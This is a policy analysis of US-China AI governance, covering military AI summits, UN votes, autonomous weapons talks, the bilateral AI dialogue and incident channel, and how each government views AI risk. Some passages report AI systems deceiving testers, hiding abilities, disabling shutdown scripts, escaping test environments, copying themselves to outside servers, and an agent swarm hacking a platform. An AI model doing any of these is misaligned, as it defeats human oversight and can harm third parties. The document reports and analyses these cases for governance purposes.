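Rivalry with China alone does not explain why the United States changed its mind. The two countries were already rivals when both endorsed the Call to Action in 2023, and when Washington endorsed the Blueprint without Beijing in 2024. By February 2026, the United States had a new administration that distrusted international governance of AI and was quarrelling with European allies.

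Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe, and doubt about the relationship's future, made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions fears that the United States might annex Greenland, the war in Ukraine, and Europe's regulation of American technology companies. Fewer countries endorsed this declaration than the previous one. Of the 85 countries at the summit, 35 had endorsed the text by the time the summit closed. RSIS counted 40 on 26 February, and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), later listed 45.

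About two thirds of the countries on Spain's list are European. Poland and the three Baltic states, which depend heavily on American protection against Russia, are missing, as one would expect if some allies did not want to endorse the declaration without Washington. But Japan and South Korea, which also depend on American protection, endorsed it, as did Britain, Canada and Australia. Transatlantic tension may therefore explain some of the missing names, and it could have made a text from a European summit less attractive to the Trump administration, but it does not obviously explain why China stayed out.

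The organisers had planned to hold the summit in the second half of 2025, and RSIS thinks governments lost some momentum during the delay. That could explain why fewer governments endorsed the declaration. It is a poor explanation for China's decision, because China sent a delegation with a prepared position and had not endorsed the previous text either.

Governments may also be tired of outcome documents. This was the third in three years, and RSIS recommends that any fourth summit concentrate on putting safeguards into practice rather than on another document. UNIDIR (2026), the UN disarmament institute where Afina works, reported its director's view that REAIM had reached "an inflection point" as UN work on the subject grew. RSIS rejects the idea that the UN talks drew support away from the summit, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored both. That shows the sponsors did not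 intend the two to compete, but a government that prefers the UN could still decide it no longer needed REAIM.

Fatigue cannot fully explain why the United States and China stayed out, because both endorsed the civilian declaration in New Delhi that same month. In New Delhi they took note of voluntary projects to spread AI, while in A Coruña the organisers wanted them to endorse a list of good practices for their armed forces, along with some openness about them. The subject and the level of detail probably mattered more than the number of earlier documents.

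Most likely, China had already decided by 2024 that REAIM's texts were not worth endorsing, and the United States also stayed out once it had a more sceptical administration and the text had become more specific. The rivalry may have made both refusals easier. American officials could argue that even mild limits would apply only to their side if China stayed out. China was also no longer the only AI power outside the agreement once the United States declined. There is no direct evidence that either government reasoned this way.

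### The votes at the United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea took the ideas from REAIM to the UN General Assembly, which adopted resolutions on military AI and international security in 2024 (79/239) and 2025 (80/58). In the second, it called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, scheduled for June 2026. Governments can compare positions at such a meeting without endorsing a text, so it was never likely to show what the United States or China would commit to.

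A separate resolution on nuclear weapons was a harder test. In resolution 80/23, adopted on 1 December 2025, the Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which a state detects an attack, decides how to respond and sends its orders. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming this. The sponsors feared that AI could distort the information leaders receive and shorten the time they have to act on it.

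The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel, France and Britain voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, the United States, France and Britain objected that the text ignored the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command systems, while Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear powers had done so among themselves. RSIS describes China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear powers, although China chose the milder vote.

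A year earlier, Biden and Xi had agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American administration had since changed, but its stated objection was to the balance of the text, not to human control. The resolution also went further than the leaders' agreement by covering whole command systems and calling for published policies. Both powers could accept a single sentence about the final decision when they agreed it between themselves, but they would not vote for a broader rule from a body in which most members have no nuclear weapons.

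### The talks on autonomous weapons

Since well before the first REAIM summit, governments have also discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. These weapons can select and attack targets without human intervention. The convention's 128 member states add protocols to the 1980 treaty to ban or restrict particular weapons, and they adopted the most recent one in 2003. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

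By late 2026 most governments wanted to start negotiations on autonomous weapons. On 29 October, a General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations on "an instrument" to address them. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, but not China. The vote somewhat overstates support for a treaty, because an "instrument" need not be binding. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban, counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

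The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for a review conference to decide what their group of government experts should do next. A draft from the Peruvian ambassador, Elmer Schialer, would have had them negotiate a protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted the protocol a year sooner.

The draft became weaker through the week. Løvold (2026) describes the changes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writing as someone who wanted a treaty. By Thursday evening, diplomats had put the main clauses in square brackets to show they had not agreed on them, and someone had proposed "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define, and later an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the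 text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they had been removed by 3:30 a.m.

The members agreed instead that their experts would "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it should be binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States argued for voluntary norms, while Russia said the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate for binding rules. Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* (2026), a Swiss news agency report, described the result as a foundation for a future framework and a binding agreement as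 out of reach for now.

Competition between the United States and China explains little of what happened in Geneva. The United States and Russia, though adversaries, both resisted a commitment to negotiate binding rules, for different stated reasons. The American position in Geneva also makes the refusal in A Coruña harder to explain as a matter of principle. In February Washington declined to endorse a set of voluntary norms for military AI, but in November it wanted voluntary norms for autonomous weapons.

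Once the experts have a draft, they are to recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The members must then agree by consensus, so the United States or Russia could block a protocol in 2028 even if every other member, including China, supported it.

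## What have Washington and Beijing agreed with each other?

Since 2024 the American and Chinese governments have agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, that their officials should meet to discuss the risks and benefits of AI, and that each side should be able to alert the other to serious AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that in November 2026 the two presidents also agreed that no major military operation should start without a human. None of this is in a treaty. Each government has published its own account of the 2026 agreements, and the accounts differ in places.

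### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting devoted to AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. They produced no joint statement, cooperation project or new rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Both sides signalled that they wanted to continue, but the effort stalled. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, conclude from this that each delegation should pair senior officials with technical experts. Officials who can speak for a government may not know how companies test a model, and the engineers who know this can't make commitments on the government's behalf.

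In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The joint statement was simple, yet the two governments needed more than a year to negotiate it, according to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. Russia was part of the difficulty, because discussing AI and nuclear weapons with Washington would visibly separate Beijing from Moscow. China went ahead anyway, which is some evidence that it took the matter seriously. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American research institute that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, also counts the agreement as a sign of China's seriousness.

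The Lima statement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warning and command systems that lead up to it, where AI could also help. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and thinks the two countries should identify red lines that both could accept. It suggests that scholars and retired officers keep working on this in unofficial talks until the governments are ready.

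### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 May 2026. By then frontier models had given both governments a new reason to talk. Shortly before the summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, pointed out that models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon do the same. Criminals could use such a model, American or Chinese, to attack a bank in either country.

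The two presidents agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Zhu (2026), *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, in China Daily. Bessent described a fairly narrow purpose, telling CNBC that the talks would look for "best practices" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to the news site Semafor. This may be difficult for China because many of the best Chinese models are open-weight. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said more generally that the two leading AI powers need to work together.

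The two governments also reported the May summit differently. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts and found that Washington advertised deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine. Both used the phrase "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) reports that the White House announced the presidents had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of removing North Korea's, but Chinese statements affirmed neither point. In September, though, China's own list of results included a sentence that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, so China's silence about an agreement the White House reports doesn't necessarily mean the report is wrong.

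American and Chinese officials met again in New York on the weekend before Xi's September state visit to Washington. They discussed AI as part of their regular trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent focused on creating a channel for AI incidents, Berkowitz reported for Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

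American officials announced the plan for this channel before the presidents met. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the next day China published a list of eight "deliverables and understandings". Both documents included a short passage on AI.

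### The September texts compared

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes or reports the American wording below, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) is the source of the Chinese wording.

| Point | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
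| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
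| Name of the technology | Both sides will use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The passages are so similar that the negotiators probably settled the wording together, and each government then inserted its own name for the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". American officials use the term for all AI, but researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything. A lawyer who took the American text literally could therefore argue that an accident with an ordinary model was not an "SI incident". The difference in wording probably won't matter until someone has to write a definition.

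Although the new name itself matters little, Chinese usage contradicts the White House's claim that both countries had agreed on it. China's text uses "AI" throughout, and so does the official Chinese account of what Xi told Trump two months later.

Both governments referred to the "next" exchange, so they presumably counted the New York talks as the first. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls it the "next round".

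The Chinese list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This memorandum is separate from the incident channel, and China does not connect it with AI. But if an AI-guided military drone strayed across a border, officials might not know which line to use.

*China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, found no major breakthroughs at the summit and described the Chinese statement as light on details.

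### What did the presidents agree in Shenzhen?

Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue's agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether officials held a separate session that month. The Korea Times had already taken "by November" to refer to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent said this meeting would advance the dialogue.

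Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC afterwards that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition".

In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account does not mention guardrails or report Trump's reply to Xi. The only agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

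Bessent announced the military understanding the next day, again on CNBC, and called it one of the major achievements of Trump's trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing it in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
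- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are different promises. The first covers every military decision that an AI system makes, however small. The second covers only major actions, but it appears to apply for as long as they last. One officer could meet the third by approving the start of an operation and leaving the rest to machines. Bessent was talking on television, and it would be unfair to read his words as closely as a treaty, but they are the only available evidence of what was agreed. No written version of the understanding seems to be public, and Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military operations.

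China probably accepts the principle. If Xi wants all AI to remain under human control, that should include AI in weapons, and the head of the Chinese delegation in A Coruña said nine months earlier that weapons must always stay under human control. The American report about Iran in May was also close to what China later published. But Bessent was promoting his President's trip, and the White House had already overstated Chinese agreement over the name "super intelligence". Most likely, the two presidents said something of this kind to each other and Bessent chose the words. China has not publicly committed itself to the words "major", "launched" or "involved", so even as evidence of shared wording, the understanding is weaker than the Lima statement, which both governments made together.

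### What remains undefined

Neither government has explained what counts as an incident. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear what would be serious enough to report through the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Two months later, the public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said only that each government should be able to warn the other quickly if something went seriously wrong with a model from its own country.

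Suppose that thieves copy a frontier model from a laboratory in California. Nobody has used it yet, and the company isn't certain that the copy is complete. A warning would be most useful to China at this point, but the company would first have to tell the American government, which would then have to admit an embarrassing failure on incomplete evidence and might reveal what an unreleased model can do. Or suppose that a Chinese model under test copies itself to outside servers and engineers delete the copies within an hour. One government might think the channel is meant for a brief loss of control like this, even with no victims, while the other might regard it as a laboratory accident that doesn't concern other countries.

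The channel's usefulness would depend partly on who staffs it. Bessent has led on AI for the American side, but the US government's model testers work at CAISI, in the Commerce Department. An official who receives a technical warning and can't judge it will lose time finding someone who can. The official may also need to reach a minister at any hour. Chinese officials have not always answered American calls on earlier hotlines.

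The two governments would also need to agree on what the recipient may do with an alert. A recipient warned of a dangerous flaw in a widely used model could use the information to protect systems or to attack them. Without some promise not to exploit it, a cautious official might wait to send the warning until engineers had fixed the flaw, when it would be much less useful.

"Major" is just as vague in the military understanding. A missile attack on an airfield would surely qualify. A cyber operation that shut down a city's electricity might not be recognized as a military operation until the power failed. Sinking a patrol boat with one drone would be a small operation, but it could start a major war.

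### Chips and global rules in the same week

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The rule also covers overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, so companies cannot avoid the export ban by keeping the chips abroad. Bessent said the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, is still the most advanced that China can buy with a licence. He added that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while trying to build their own, an effort he thought was probably many years behind.

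The restrictions did not break any promise about AI, because neither government's September text mentions chips. MacCarthy and Schonander had advised in July that the dialogue should leave out export controls, policy on open models and Chinese access to American models, and concentrate on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and AI systems that fail. The presidents still met and discussed AI despite the new rule, which suggests that AI talks and export controls can be kept apart for a while. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the chip restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal among the things that could test the wider relationship.

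Bessent said that competition would not affect the military understanding, but in the same interview he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. A Chinese official could reasonably worry that if Beijing admitted a serious incident with a Chinese model, Washington would cite it to justify the next round of controls.

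Trump also used the APEC meeting to reject global regulation of AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) both contrast this with Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate on safety. The contrast is real, but it arises partly because Trump was talking about global rules and Xi about bilateral coordination. Trump can refuse rules from an international body and still accept a few guardrails he has negotiated himself, which fits his administration's earlier preference for dealing with countries directly.

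It is less clear how much Trump wants the guardrails. In September, when he and Xi agreed on the alert system, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November, he may have put more emphasis on keeping guardrails to a "minimum" than on having them.

### Do narrow steps achieve more than declarations?

The main advantage of the bilateral talks is that they include both the United States and China. Ministers in Seoul agreed on the most concrete text about severe risks, but China did not join them, and the Paris statement went ahead without the United States. An exchange on how to test frontier models would include the two countries that build nearly all of them, and they would not need to agree with 80 others about development or trade. China would also not have to endorse a text that America's allies had drafted first. In Lima, the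 two governments agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither voted for the broader UN resolution a year later.

A narrow promise is also easier to check than a statement that a government has "resolved to cooperate". Officials on both sides will know whether the incident channel exists, whether someone answers it, and whether a warning arrived before the press reported the incident. Confidence-building measures like this channel can help even if each government distrusts the other's aims. If an AI system malfunctions and causes damage abroad, an early message that it was an accident might prevent retaliation.

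Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make the stability between the two leaders "more durable and institutionalized". Such channels may remain in place after either leader leaves office.

Sceptics can point to Geneva, where the two sides also talked constructively and said they wanted to continue, yet two years later their governments were again announcing a new dialogue. Carnegie supported trying again but thought it appropriate to doubt official talks, as some former American officials did. Some of the critics Semafor described went further and thought a dialogue could backfire. This disagreement does not follow party lines in Washington.

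The dialogue also depends heavily on trade diplomacy and on two men. The Treasury Secretary leads it on the American side, and officials discussed AI in New York as part of trade consultations. This helps because the trade teams meet often and can get decisions from their presidents, but a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could interrupt talks about AI accidents.

People who want cooperation disagree about how ambitious the dialogue should be. MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest exchange of technical practice without negotiations, and they fear letting it resemble arms control. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, argues that the two countries should also explore how fast companies push frontier AI forward. Neither government's September text mentions limiting that speed. A modest exchange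 would address a good part of the danger if the main concern is criminals obtaining a model or one side misreading an accident, but even monthly exchanges of testing methods could fail to reduce any danger that comes from the race itself.

On the public record, the bilateral steps have better prospects than the summit declarations but have not yet accomplished more. The Bletchley declaration describes what could go wrong more fully than anything the two governments have published together. So far they have only promised to create the incident channel, but it could become a minimum commitment that each country carries out through its own agencies. No declaration has secured such a commitment from both of them.

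Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expects them to address the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which expires in January. As of early December, neither government seems to have announced that AI will be on the agenda.

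## Do the two governments fear the same things about AI?

The September texts commit Washington and Beijing to talk about the "risks and benefits" of AI but do not name any risks. Many people would name "uncontrolled AI", which can mean at least four things. People might lose control of an AI system. Criminals or terrorists might misuse a system that follows their instructions, above all for cyberattacks or biological weapons. An accident might set off a crisis between states. Or AI might harm a country's political order, for instance by spreading ideas that its government considers dangerous.

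A single event can raise several of these fears. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, recall that in July an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a loss of control, but it would have been misuse if a gang had directed the agents. If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank, Beijing might have mistaken it for an attack by the American government.

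Both governments clearly fear misuse of AI, especially in cyberattacks. Recent Chinese policy documents discuss loss of control over AI much more than the Trump administration's do. Both governments have started to prepare for accidents. Each government's fears about political order are partly about the other government.

### Loss of control

In October 2023, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which called on developers to keep AI under human control at all times. TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, then turned the initiative into guidance for companies and officials. It published *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* in 2024 and has published a new version every September since.

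The latest, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), explicitly addresses loss of control. The committee warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people may not be able to foresee or control how fast or in what direction it develops. It lists models that deceive their testers, hide their abilities, acquire unauthorised permissions or refuse instructions. It also cites industry reports of models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, and of others that broke out of a test environment into real systems to get a better score. One of the framework's five principles concerns preventing loss of control, and the committee wants research towards agreed rules for catastrophic risks.

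Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls the framework a benchmark that regulators may follow. It is not law, but it represents more than one office's opinion. In their Carnegie Endowment article *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that leading Chinese laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, had contributed to the previous version, and already saw growing concern about loss of control in it.

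But TC260 also makes developing AI its "first priority", and Chinese officials are often concerned with more ordinary problems. Wang Zhiwei, of a technical centre under China's internet regulator, asked for better tests for poisoned training data and for back doors in open-source components when he discussed the new framework with state television, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). A Chinese report on agents has a similar balance, according to the newsletter aisafetychina's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Most of the report covers data leaks, unauthorised tool use and failures that spread between systems, although it includes ways for people to intervene.

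Xi still uses the language of 2023. In July he told a Shanghai conference that "human wisdom and international consensus" should guide AI, as Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) reported. In Washington in September, he said AI development should be "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

Trump's public position is close to the opposite of Xi's. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump called fears about AI a hoax earlier in September. On the morning of his meeting with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Prosecutors can deter people from misusing a model, but that doesn't help if nobody controls the model. According to China's account of the meeting, Trump told Xi that AI "concerns the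 future of humanity", which sounds more like Xi than like Trump's own posts.

The administration's policy documents are less dismissive of AI's risks than the President is. In America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the White House called for research into how AI systems work internally and how to control them, mainly because the armed forces can't safely rely on a system whose behaviour they can't predict. The plan's subtitle is "Winning the Race", and later policy has the same priority. When the White House proposed national AI legislation in March 2026, its adviser David Sacks argued that differing state laws could "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race", according to *The White House Releases A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Yao and Lin, 2026). The American government worries about unreliable AI but has largely stopped warning of a catastrophe.

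### Misuse by criminals and terrorists

Misuse is the easiest fear for the two governments to share because neither has to admit that its own AI companies might fail. The 2023 Chinese initiative called for joint efforts to keep AI from terrorists and organised criminals. In its plan, the White House cited cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as reasons for the government to test frontier models.

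Cyberattacks are the clearest shared fear. In Framework 3.0, TC260 warns that an attacker can now carry out a complex attack with instructions in ordinary language, and that defences built around known attack patterns may fail. American policy has moved in the same direction. In June, Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI innovation and security, which is listed in *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that the order called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. This suggests that the administration takes at least some warnings about AI seriously.

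Biological risk has had a firmer place in American policy than in Chinese policy. The White House plan would make institutions that receive federal money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that one 2024 draft of a Chinese safety standard, from the committee TC260, mentioned AI's use in making chemical and biological weapons, but the committee removed the passage from a later draft. The paper also reports that a Chinese state think tank tested models for hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. That test checked whether a model produced forbidden text, whereas an American tester would measure how much the model helps someone build a weapon. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to answer and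 still be dangerous once someone had removed its safeguards.

That difference matters most for open-weight models. TC260 acknowledges that users can remove their safeguards and that developers can't fix every copy. But it is just as critical of closed models, whose rules outsiders can't easily inspect. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, gave the UN Security Council a practical argument for openness: when his company tried to defend itself in July, the safeguards on closed American models blocked its requests, so it used an open Chinese model instead. The two governments could therefore disagree about whether to restrict open models, even though both want to keep dangerous abilities from criminals.

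### Accidents that set off a crisis

Official texts discuss AI accidents mainly as a domestic problem. China's TC260 warns that an AI agent pursuing a legitimate goal could decide on its own to attack a computer system and, in serious cases, cause widespread damage without warning. It calls for monitoring and emergency response. The American plan also calls for agencies to prepare for AI incidents. Neither document gives much guidance on how a government could determine within an hour whether a power grid failure was an accident or an act of war.

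The incident channel, which Washington proposed and Beijing accepted, is the better evidence of this fear. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that by setting it up the two countries would acknowledge "shared vulnerabilities".

### Harm to political order

China has the longer record of regulating AI's influence on public opinion. Its rules require companies to register algorithms that could mobilise the public and to complete security assessments, and Sheehan and Singer describe the Communist Party's focus on "information content" as unwavering. In the 2023 initiative, China also opposed using AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. The party permits no organised opposition, so it sees a chatbot that discusses banned subjects freely as a safety problem.

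The Trump administration treats much of this control as a danger in itself. The AI Action Plan told officials to remove references to misinformation from the government's main guide to AI risk, to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to buy only models free of ideological bias. So a model that avoids a subject banned in China might meet a Chinese safety requirement but do worse in an American evaluation.

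A declaration could hide this disagreement behind a phrase such as "information integrity", which China accepted in Paris and the United States did not. Even a minimum commitment that both could carry out would be hard to write, because one government would require what the other was trying to prevent. The two could still agree about cyberattacks if they left political content out.

### Comparing the documents

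Siddiqui and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of what the two countries have written about AI. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 from China and 14 from the United States, including laws, government standards and company papers. Researchers read them line by line in the original languages and labeled 430 passages by the risk or policy each discussed. Two authors then separately rated the overlap between the countries' views on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled their differences by discussion.

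The two countries' concerns overlapped strongly on unreliable systems and on users' lack of information about how AI reaches its results. The overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, bias and several other risks, and weak only on privacy. The countries agreed less about what to do. Both wanted to test models and use AI to improve safety, but the overlap was weak on legal liability, disclosure, and controls on data and computing power. Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that the two governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and how to keep models from non-state actors, and that technical bodies work on the reliability of commercial products.

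These results are better evidence of shared vocabulary than of shared government priorities. Companies wrote nearly half of the Chinese passages. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from nine executive-branch documents, many of them from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. The researchers acknowledge this and point to continuity between administrations on issues like technical standards and export controls. They also note the change of tone, quoting Vice President Vance's line that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety".

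The balance of concern about loss of control seems to have shifted since 2024. Siddiqui and colleagues found "some evidence" of Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or evade oversight, but much wider discussion in the United States. American companies and researchers still discuss the danger constantly, but the Chinese government now has a more detailed official account of it than the US government does.

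### Safety research that rivals could share

The two governments may find it awkward to study even a danger they both fear, because research that makes AI safer can also make it more powerful or reveal secrets. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) considered four kinds of research and asked whether each would push the most advanced AI forward, help the rival more, expose sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by planting a back door.

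They judged verification methods and shared protocols to be the easier areas. Verification can confirm a country's existing claim, such as how much computing power it used to train a model, without revealing new abilities. A protocol mostly records what both sides already know. One of their examples is a common definition of an "AI incident", which the incident channel lacks.

Shared infrastructure is harder because computers bought for safety research can also train a more powerful model. Joint evaluations are also harder because testers often need special techniques to draw out a model's full abilities, and a rival could use those techniques to improve its own models. To measure the danger AI poses to a country's power grid, researchers may also need to know where the grid is weak.

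Bucknall and colleagues based these conclusions on argument and historical comparison, not experiment, and they did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation. The two governments agree most about cyber misuse, but if the researchers are right, that is where detailed joint testing would give away the most. Research on systems for supervising AI carries less risk in their view, but it addresses loss of control, the fear that Trump dismisses. Officials could still agree on which dangers to test for, and when, while keeping the tests themselves secret.

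Scientists already cooperate more than governments do. Bucknall and colleagues found that American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign author.

### What scientists have agreed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have produced much stronger statements than any government has endorsed. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and Tsinghua University's Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin started the dialogues in October 2023. The group has met five times, most recently in London in April 2026.

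At their first meeting, scientists from China and the West called for coordinated global action against uncontrolled frontier AI. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). In Beijing five months later, they warned that misuse and loss of control could pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". Their proposed red lines included AI copying itself without human approval and deceiving regulators.

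The London meeting was about misuse. The scientists warned in their statement that non-state actors with limited skills might have some of a state's cyberattack methods within a year, according to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), an account from Zhang's institute, 清华大学智能产业研究院. They asked governments to work together against AI cyberattacks and biological misuse, which is much closer to what Washington and Beijing already accept than the red lines were.

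The participants do not represent their governments, and neither government seems to have adopted the spending target. But in China they work close to people who write policy. Yao and Bengio took part in a July 2025 meeting in Shanghai where a deputy mayor and an official from the state planning agency's innovation centre spoke. At the same meeting, a state think tank, Tsinghua and other institutions published safety commitments for Chinese companies that covered frontier risks (汪, 2025, *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*). Framework 3.0 later covered deception of testers, which resembles one of the scientists' red lines. The scientists may not have been the reason, because by then the committee also had real incidents to cite.

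The Western scientists have less influence on the current US government. Bengio has co-chaired the UN's scientific panel on AI, and Trump rejects UN control of AI as a "globalist scheme". The dialogues are good evidence that experts from both countries can agree on what would be dangerous. They are some evidence of where Chinese policy may go, but very little evidence of what the White House will do.

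### Is the talk of safety a tactic?

Some Americans suspect that Beijing talks about safety to slow the United States, which is ahead, or to look responsible to other countries. The suspicion has some basis. Roytburg noticed that Xi's remarks about human control in September closely matched what speakers had told the Security Council the day before. The remarks let Beijing appear to be the responsible party during a visit on which Xi wanted looser American controls on chips. TC260's Framework 3.0 is also partly diplomatic. It lists other countries' export controls, including American ones, among the safety risks, and it recommends China's own AI organisation, WAICO, as a forum for governance.

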